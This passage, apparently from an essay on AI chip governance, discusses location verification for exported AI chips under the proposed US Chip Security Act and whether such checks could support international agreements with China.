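Location checks may get their first large trial through American export controls. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods tested this way could later support international agreements. The engineering experience would be valuable, but China would have little reason to trust a system the United States had built to keep chips from it. A shared agency would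 need operators whom both governments accepted to run the servers that time the chips' replies.
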